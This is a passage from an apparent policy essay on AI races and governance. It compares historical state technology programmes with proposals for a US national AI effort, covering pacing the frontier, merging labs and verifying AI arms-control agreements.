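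People still disagree about what MITI wanted. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it wanted to do basic research that would benefit the whole world, and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The free software fits this account, as does MITI's invitation to foreign organisations to take part, though none joined. But foreign governments had good reason to doubt it. MITI's earlier projects had helped Japanese firms take markets from American ones, and it had wanted companies to help pay for this one.

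### The American response

Western governments reacted to the Fifth Generation project before it had produced any results. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed its announcement. The table compares the Japanese project with four of the best-known Western programmes.

| Programme | Years | Public money | Military part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1993 | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | None |
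| Strategic Computing, US | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | The Pentagon ran and paid for it |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £200 million, plus £150 million from industry | The defence ministry was one of three sponsors |
| ESPRIT (first phase), European Community | 1984–1988 | About 750 million European currency units, matched by participants | None |
| Sematech, US | From 1987 | $500 million over five years, matched by chip makers | The Pentagon paid, but the aim was largely commercial |

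DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the US Strategic Computing programme. The original plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Industry would build these, drawing on university research. But only $48 million (16 per cent) of the $295 million planned for the first three years was for the military systems. Most of the rest was for chips, computers and AI methods that civilian industry could also use.

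Competition with Japan helped DARPA get the money. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, used Japanese spending to justify his first proposal in 1982. Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also went to Japan to see the threat for themselves. They came back sure that Japan was far behind the United States in AI and on the wrong path.

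They warned Congress about Japan anyway. Cooper later admitted that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members. Many in Congress already believed it. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had told a House committee about the danger, and a senior congressional aide urged Cooper to spend much more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Congress approved the programme before the end of 1983.

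In this case a civilian AI project in Japan, a US ally, helped to produce a military AI programme in the United States. Congress feared Japan, but DARPA's leaders mostly did not share that fear and used it to justify the programme. A foreign programme can apparently provoke a response even when the best-informed officials are not worried, because it gives them an argument for something they already want.

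Besides Japan's project, Roland and Shiman credit President Reagan's rising defence budget, the partnership between Kahn and Cooper, and a belief among computer scientists that chips, computers and AI were all ready for major advances. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, attributes the programme to the armed forces' need for much faster computers. Kahn wanted to revive university computer research after the budget cuts of the 1970s and would probably have asked for money anyway, but Japan's project seems to have affected how much he got and how soon.

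DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the navy got two useful planning systems. Research on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. The programme also funded software for planning military transport. Some people thought this software had repaid all the spending on AI by helping the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. In the late 1980s DARPA shifted the remaining work towards faster computers for science and quietly dropped the original goal.

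Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those ten years. They give Strategic Computing only part of the credit, because many other American efforts contributed and Japan had chosen an unpromising approach. An official in 1993 could easily have said that the United States had won a race against Japan, even though Japan had barely competed.

Japan did not respond to the American programme by expanding its own. MITI kept to the plan it had made before Strategic Computing existed, then cut the budget. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, so it had little reason to see American military AI as a threat. The episode supports the premise that governments notice foreign programmes and react to them, but it provides little evidence about what a hostile nuclear power would do.

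American companies responded too. By 1985, twenty-one of them had joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a private research consortium with a budget approaching $70 million a year. Congress relaxed competition law in 1984 so that firms could do such research together. Sematech followed in 1987, after Japanese firms had taken much of the market for memory chips.

### Britain and Europe

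Britain first tried to cooperate with Japan. The Japanese were mainly interested in British academic work on AI, and the AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly compared working with them to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". The British government then set up the Alvey programme, in which companies and universities carried out about 200 joint projects on chips, software and AI.

Ray, who helped to evaluate Alvey, credits it with building lasting links between British industry and universities. But the programme did not make British companies more competitive. Their market share fell while it ran, and several major firms came partly or wholly under foreign ownership. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation project, bought control of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

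ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, likewise produced technical knowledge but had no formal way of linking its projects to customers' needs. A smaller private effort did better in this respect. The French firm Bull, the German firm Siemens and ICL opened a joint laboratory in Munich in 1984 without government funding. With about 50 researchers, it could change its plans as technology changed, unlike MITI's laboratory.

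Some European programmes responded to the United States instead. In 1985 President Mitterrand of France launched Eureka, a programme of largely commercial research, in answer to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. In DARPA's case a civilian programme helped to provoke a military one, and Eureka shows that the reverse can also happen.

Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* argues that the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research. He writes that European companies and universities previously had little contact, even within one country. He considers the planning the most valuable part of the project, because MITI gathered the best information from around the world and built agreement on what to do next. On this view, the response to an exaggerated threat did some good. It wasted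 money, but the technology was too weak for rushed development to cause a disaster.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government began in May 2020, combined strong state direction with a civilian product. The health department and the Pentagon ran it. They chose several vaccine candidates, paid for trials and factories, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They also used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies. By October 2020 the budget was about $18 billion. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

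The companies kept much of their independence. Pfizer accepted an advance order worth almost $2 billion but took no federal money to develop its vaccine. In September 2020, nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The race did not lead the companies to abandon safety tests, probably because they all needed approval from the same kind of independent regulator and needed customers to trust the result.

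Other countries were also racing to develop a vaccine. Russia approved one in August 2020, before large trials had finished, and named it Sputnik V. Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian hackers of trying to steal vaccine research. But the pandemic gave every government a reason to hurry, whatever the United States did. An effective American vaccine did not make anyone in Russia less safe, and no country built up its armed forces in response to the American programme.

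In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes this model as an alternative to a Manhattan Project. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power, fund a few ambitious projects and protect the labs from spies, while private companies would still lead most of the research. The target would be a system that could do ten years of AI research in one year. Laye expects such a programme to reach that target within a year.

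That target undermines the comparison with Warp Speed. A vaccine has a narrow purpose, and foreign scientists can test what it does, whereas a system that speeds up AI research tenfold could give its owner the sudden lead that a rival fears. A government could therefore work with companies just as Warp Speed did and still alarm China.

### How far the cases apply to AI

In the first three cases, people overestimated what a rival was doing. American scientists feared a German bomb, American analysts counted missiles that did not exist, and members of Congress expected Japan to take over AI. Better intelligence would have helped but would not always have been enough. Cooper and Kahn had good information about Japan and used the threat anyway, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a competitor.

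The cases differ from frontier AI in ways that matter for the argument. The Manhattan Project's contractors worked to the army's orders on a product with no other buyer, and Japan's computer makers joined a project they did not much want. Today's frontier labs would probably keep building without a state programme, so stopping such a programme would slow AI much less than stopping the Manhattan Project would have slowed the bomb. The labs also sell their models around the world, so a rival can learn a lot about American AI by using them, whereas Stalin had to rely on spies and the absence of journal articles to learn about the American bomb.

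No past programme tests the fear of losing control of the technology itself. A bomb does not act on its own, and the AI of the 1980s could do little of what its makers wanted. The last premise, that a race makes everyone worse off, therefore has the least historical evidence on its most serious point.

The choice of cases can also bias the lesson. People who warn against racing tend to pick races that turned out to be based on a mistake, which makes restraint look safe. Other cases suggest that restraint can be dangerous. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take years longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans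 were cheating.

Supporters of a national AI programme have their own bias towards the Manhattan Project as an example, because it was a famous success. But nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government controlled nearly every step of making them. Modern armies also depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet governments mostly buy these, or the things made with them, from industries that also serve civilians. If frontier AI is more like electricity, a government could get what its armed forces need without taking over the labs, and the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what a rival would do.

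*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people already cite them as models. Vermeer thinks rules like those for nuclear technology would suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses little risk could have much looser rules, like the internet's. Vermeer is writing about how to govern AI, but the same features help in choosing precedents for whether a programme would provoke a race. A secretive project to train a superintelligence in huge data centres would have much in common with the project to build the atomic bomb. Government contracts for ordinary AI models have more in common with Strategic Computing, which cost a billion dollars and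 provoked no arms race.

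## Competition among companies inside a national effort

A government that directs AI companies changes how they compete with one another. It can give some of them advantages that smaller firms can't get, end a rivalry by merging the rivals, or intensify one by offering contracts that they all want. American AI companies compete for places in US government programmes, whereas Japan's government had to persuade computer makers to join the Fifth Generation project.

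### Contracts as the prize

Competition for military contracts can weaken the conditions companies attach to their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted any lawful use. A lab that holds out alone loses the business without preventing the use it objects to. If every lab insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have a harder choice, but any one of them could win the contract by dropping those limits first.

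Military spending also attracts investors. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes an October event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where a market researcher presented defence as an investment opportunity. The researcher said that the US government was allocating $1 trillion to defence for the first time, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. The $13.5 billion is 1.35 per cent of the total and is small next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centres. It probably matters more to start-ups, which may build for the military because investors will fund such work.

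The companies that want this work also help shape the rules. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reports that large technology companies were proposing ways to keep federal contracts coming while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures.

### The unpublished review framework

On 1 August officials finished the framework for the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump had ordered in June. Three days later they described it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and said they would not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations.

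The public knows about the framework's contents from people familiar with the briefing. According to Nolan, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights secret), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the nearly finished model stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's employees have limited access to it. Some "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, but the government has not said who they are.

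Suppose a hospital is choosing between a government-reviewed model from a large lab and an unreviewed open-weight model from a small one. The hospital cannot see what the review covers, so it may treat the review as a seal of approval. The small lab can't easily respond, because it doesn't know whether it could submit its model or what it would have to show. Trusted partners might also build products on a new model before their competitors have seen it.

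But the framework could help smaller competitors too. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. If a model earns most of its money in six months, a 30-day wait could take up a sixth of that time, while a company releasing open weights would not have to wait. There are no public figures on whether customers prefer reviewed models, so the complaint that the framework entrenches the largest labs is plausible but unproven.

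Secrecy may also make the reviews less useful. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Gold (2026) first reported, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

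Requests for information about the framework have not worked. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Foreign governments, like the small labs, can only guess at what the framework contains. An analyst in Beijing may know that the National Security Agency selects the models but cannot tell whether the reviewers are looking for dangers or for tools to use.

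### National champions

A *national champion* is usually a company that a government favours to help it compete with foreign companies. In 1966, for example, France merged smaller computer makers into a single company to compete with IBM and supported it with public money for years.

In mid-November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen companies as champions, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* lists the likely benefits as faster export licences, government support for business abroad and access to federal finance. The aim is to win foreign customers who might otherwise buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

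The plan builds on an export programme that already selects some groups of companies over others. In July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced that groups had submitted 78 applications. The Commerce Department chose 33 of these groups on 16 November. Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups because several lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) treats the champion title as a separate announcement still to come.

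Each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. This favours large firms, because a small lab that makes only a model has to persuade others to join it. A second route, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for a single foreign deal and supply only the parts that deal needs.

The rules also decide whose technology the groups can sell. Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value had to come from American manufacturing, and the models had to come from majority American-owned companies. Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were barred. The institute warned that the choice would depend largely on the Commerce Department's discretion, without clear scoring criteria. Companies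 hoping to be chosen therefore have good reason to please officials on unrelated matters too.

The title may not protect companies much. While officials prepared to honour Anthropic, government lawyers were defending its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The treasury secretary had just given Nvidia ten days to explain how it had complied with chip export rules.

This programme intensifies competition with Chinese companies. Competition at home continues, because the chosen groups still have to bid against one another for customers. The programme mostly adds state support to a commercial race. It also has American diplomats do the selling, so a country choosing between two AI suppliers may feel that it is choosing between two governments.

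### How companies use the foreign threat

Companies can get more from a government if they present their own interests as national ones. American technology companies have often done this by pointing to China:

| Company | What it warned of | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones | To stay in one piece |
| OpenAI, 2025 | America would lose the AI race if only Chinese labs could train freely on copyrighted work | A legal right to train on such work, and relief from state AI laws |
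| Anthropic, 2025 | Smuggled chips would help Chinese labs catch up | Tighter chip export controls |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Export controls would hand customers to Huawei | Looser chip export controls |

Facebook's argument appeared in notes photographed during Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony. Nvidia and Anthropic cited the same rival to argue for opposite policies, and each asked for the policy that suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the labs that would buy them. Either company could still be right, and both may believe what they say.

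It is harder to show that such claims change policy. OpenAI got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulation. He also argues that unrestrained development is key to beating China. But much of the industry had lobbied to block state regulation, and five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws. The companies' public statements are consistent with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors built up the story of a race to superintelligence, but they don't show how many officials already believed that story.

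Some popular reasons for thinking that China is about to catch up with the United States in AI are weak. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines several of them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which undercuts the claim that Chinese researchers are going home. State surveillance and one-sided access to internet content are also said to give China more training data, although Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to share the data they hold. On China's larger electricity supply, Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that the real constraint is advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace.

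These points weaken the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but a country several months behind can still build dangerous systems.

### The naval scare of 1909

Arms makers were accused of the same thing before the First World War. H. H. Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which three shipbuilders had set up to compete with Armstrong and Vickers, the dominant suppliers of heavy naval guns in Britain. From 1906 he warned the government that the German arms maker Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make big guns and their mountings, at a time when his own company needed orders for the same equipment.

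The government did little about his warnings for almost three years. In March 1909 ministers heard him in person, while they were deciding how many *dreadnoughts* (the most powerful battleships of the time) to build. The Admiralty wanted six that year, and ministers who hoped to save money wanted four. The cabinet agreed on four, with four more if necessary. The Conservative opposition campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and in July the government ordered the extra four. The navy minister had warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but it had nine.

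Critics of the arms trade later blamed Mulliner for the scare, but historians think he played a smaller part in it. Matthew Seligmann, who studied the Admiralty's intelligence records, found that the Admiralty had its own reasons to think Germany was building ships faster. This was partly true, because the German navy had promised shipyards the orders for two ships before parliament voted the money. Mulliner's evidence probably strengthened a case that the Admiralty already wanted to make, much as Japan's computer project later helped DARPA get money from Congress.

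He gained little from it himself. He lost his post in 1909 and claimed that the government had refused to place orders with his company while he ran it. The company replaced him with the navy's former director of ordnance and then received orders.

A frontier lab today may have more influence than Mulliner did. The Admiralty could check his claims against reports from its own attaché in Berlin, but officials who want to know how soon AI will automate research depend heavily on information from the companies trying to automate it.

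### Slowing down without losing the lead

Some of the people who warn about China also want to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of frontier labs organised a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development before competition made joint restraint impossible. The article objects that government-backed pacing could make the few companies at the frontier indispensable to writing the rules.

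Dario Amodei set out a version of the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Qian quotes it, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and Chinese labs continue at full speed. If the Americans halve their speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month. After 18 months they have made nine months' progress and the lead is gone, but they have gained nine extra months for safety work. A complete pause would also gain them nine months before China caught up.

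The limit is looser if Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. Labs can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*, so slower American releases would give Chinese labs less to copy. If the American slowdown also reduced Chinese speed by a quarter, the same lead would last 36 months and the Americans would gain 18 months for safety. Measures against distillation would widen the lead, but they would also make Chinese progress depend less on American labs.

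Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If people judge the threat by their fear of losing, no lead will feel safe and the slowdown will never begin. Building American AI faster is one way to widen the lead, but it defeats the purpose of slowing down.

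On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed stopping points instead. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the two would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control.

This plan also uses up the lead. If it takes three months to show that safeguards are adequate at each limit, a nine-month lead allows three pauses before a Chinese lab outside the agreement would have caught up. American labs may also need legal protection, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act has allowed the government to approve voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims, but nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify.

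Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and multiply the inverses of these probabilities together. For *n* words, perplexity is the *n*th root of the result:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

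If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 64, and the perplexity is its cube root, 4. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a limit would set how low it could go.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work on the problem together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using this measure would also push labs towards *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and engineers reward its successes. Such training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text.

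Figures that Qian cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis support Kaplan's objection. The initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to take 7 per cent by late 2026. The share for later training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. A perplexity limit would mainly restrain initial training, which uses a shrinking share of the computing power.

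Bad measurement would also make it hard to know how much of the American lead was left. Anyone can calculate the perplexity of a Chinese open-weight model, but outsiders can't do this for a model that a lab or an army keeps secret. American labs would have to slow down based on an estimate of their lead, and officials who feared a hidden Chinese model would want to end the slowdown early.

### One national project or several

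A government could merge competing labs' frontier work into one project instead of asking the labs to agree. In the formal models, competitors usually rush less when there are fewer of them, but a merger would also affect security, speed and the distribution of power.

A single project may be easier to protect. Suppose three labs have similar models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to foreign spies in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that spies get at least one model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. One project is safer if its own risk is below that, and government protection might bring it far below. However, spies would try harder to get into a project that held all the country's best work, and a single disloyal employee could expose more. The case for merging is also weaker if one lab is well ahead, because a thief has much less to gain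 from the others.

A single project could apply one strict set of safety rules without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore them. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how often labs' own policies, as of 2025, called for new danger tests as a model grew. OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in method, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, that means six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. While labs compete, the one that tests most often faces extra delay that its rivals do not.

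Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise but describes what a centralised project would need. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to reject new training runs. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could pursue safety complaints anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings could go through a system like CRITIC, which was set up in 1959 for American intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

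None of this would help if the project's leaders were determined to finish first. A single project would also have less protection against its own mistakes. If it relied on a flawed safety test, there might be no other American lab using a different one.

It is unclear whether merging the companies would speed up the work. Schneier and Sanders want public ownership partly because it would end "dueling training runs", in which each company spends heavily on a model much like its competitors'. A merged project could use the saved chips to move faster, or it could train fewer models. It might also lose researchers to any remaining private lab, because Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let people leave if they objected. The Fifth Generation project suggests that a single official plan can keep resources committed to the wrong method. A merged project that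 moved faster would alarm China more and leave less time for safety, unless its leaders used the extra lead to proceed more cautiously.

Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. That looks unlikely for Anthropic, which was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. But they also make a democratic argument that does not depend on the market, which is that a few executives already control the most important models and Congress could supervise a public laboratory more closely than investors supervise a private one.

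A single project risks giving the few people in charge more power than any executive has now, with no competing lab to expose abuses or offer unhappy staff another job. Several labs under common security and safety rules would keep some of these checks, though they would still have a reason to hurry. Anthropic could put limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contract because it was a separate company that could refuse to sell. In a single state project, those limits would have to come from the law, and Congress has passed few rules on either subject.

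## Civilian uses: when they reassure rivals and when they hide weapons

American AI companies sell similar models to banks, hospitals and the Pentagon, so a rival has to judge how much of their work is military. A single national AI project would be easy to recognise from abroad. Civilian customers may reassure the rival because they give a company an ordinary reason to build a huge data centre, but serving them may also help conceal a weapons programme.

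### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions of a technology. It depends on what the versions look like, how they are developed, where they are deployed and how fast one can become the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy armour and large guns. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the opposite example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

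*Integration* is how deeply a technology is embedded in both military and civilian life. Armies and companies use drones for dozens of jobs but nuclear technology for only a few.

When distinguishability is low, states cannot verify an arms control agreement with satellite photographs alone and need inspectors on the ground. If integration is also high, those inspectors learn too much. For example, someone who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also see how the country builds its other drones, and could use this knowledge to copy them or plan an attack on the factory.

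Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few difficulties. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements but restricted inspections or did without them. |
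| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, on narrow activities or with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

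The pattern fits the theory well, but there are few cases, and the results depend on judgements about how easy it is to tell civilian and military uses apart. The list also leaves out technologies that support weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as microprocessors and electricity. Much of AI is closer to these than to a missile, so its place in the table is based on analogy.

### Rockets grew apart and satellites grew together

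In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could already photograph the main Soviet launch sites. But the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans could not tell from the photographs which rockets were weapons. The United States asked to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

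Both armies then moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites. By 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, which made the 1972 missile limits much easier to negotiate.

Satellite cameras had also improved by then, and the two sides' forces were closer to equal. But the 1971 American intelligence report attributes the change to differences between the rockets, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation.

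Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early ones did a few simple jobs, and American officials were confident that they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned such weapons without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, both countries developed spacecraft that could dock with other spacecraft, an ability that could be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

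Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but found no way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". By then, American forces relied on satellites for surveillance and precision strikes, and companies relied on them too.

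The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the collapse in relations between the two countries that followed does not explain why they stalled. The same two governments could still agree on missiles, whose military version they could recognise, and they signed a second missile agreement in June 1979.

Inspections are easier to accept at a site with only one kind of secret. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every departing truck for a banned type of missile. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology. They still saw an advantage in inspections, because a Soviet government that knew West Germany was not building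 a bomb would have less reason to attack it.

### Training runs, models and weapons

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable". Katzke and Futerman also conclude from the theory that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but they make an exception for superintelligence projects.

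These judgements treat AI as one technology. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, separates its parts and rates how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use of each. The rating is very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for weapons hardware. Training runs, finished models and weapons therefore need separate answers:

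| | Can outsiders tell civilian from military? | Integration | The rule that is easiest to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | They can detect the run but not its purpose | High | A limit on all runs above a certain size |
| Finished models | Hardly at all | High | Required tests of what a model can do |
| AI in warships, large aircraft and missiles | Yes for the vehicle, no for its software | High in armed forces | A limit on the number of vehicles |
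| AI in small drones and hacking tools | Hardly at all | High | A ban on certain attacks |

A frontier training run is easy to detect, but its purpose is hard to determine because the data centre looks the same whether the model will write advertisements or plan air strikes. A ban on military training runs would therefore fall in the dead zone. A limit on all large runs would avoid the need to tell military runs from civilian ones, although inspectors might still learn too much.

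Daley considers a milder rule requiring the United States and China to declare every run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would give both countries some warning without slowing either. Daley thinks they might accept it if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that was ahead and expected to stay ahead permanently would have good reason to hide its progress.

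A limit on the computing power used in a training run has other weaknesses. Developers might divide a run among several companies or countries to stay under the limit. They also keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a run below the limit could eventually produce the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing power on each answer.

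Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months:

- security features inside the chips could record what they do
- devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors could measure things like electricity use
- whistleblowers could report violations
- inspectors could interview staff
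- intelligence agencies could spy

The sensors would help inspectors check a data centre's declared projects against its electricity use. If it used enough electricity for 100 units of computing and the projects accounted for only 70, inspectors would ask about the other 30. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could still get around the methods that use chips and devices, and that these methods need much more research. Whistleblowers and interviews are available sooner, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

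Better monitoring can also make an agreement less attractive. Records of when chips are busy or broken could show how fast a lab works and how reliable a country's computing is. Daley fears a cycle in which a state restricts what inspectors can see, the other side becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, and the first state then worries even more about spying.

In 1963, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which needed inspectors. An AI agreement might similarly cover huge training runs and leave out smaller ones.

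Finished models are the hardest to sort into civilian and military. Someone can copy the weights unnoticed, and a developer can adapt a civilian model to military work with a small amount of extra training. Hickey suggests that inspectors could learn more from the data used for that extra training than from the much larger, more general data used before it. But an army may be able to use a civilian model without retraining it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about two conditions in a contract, which no foreign inspector could have found in the weights.

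General models also make it harder for a country to show that a weapon has a limited purpose. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it because it would do little against Russian missiles. A more general system that could learn to intercept other types of missile would have been less reassuring.

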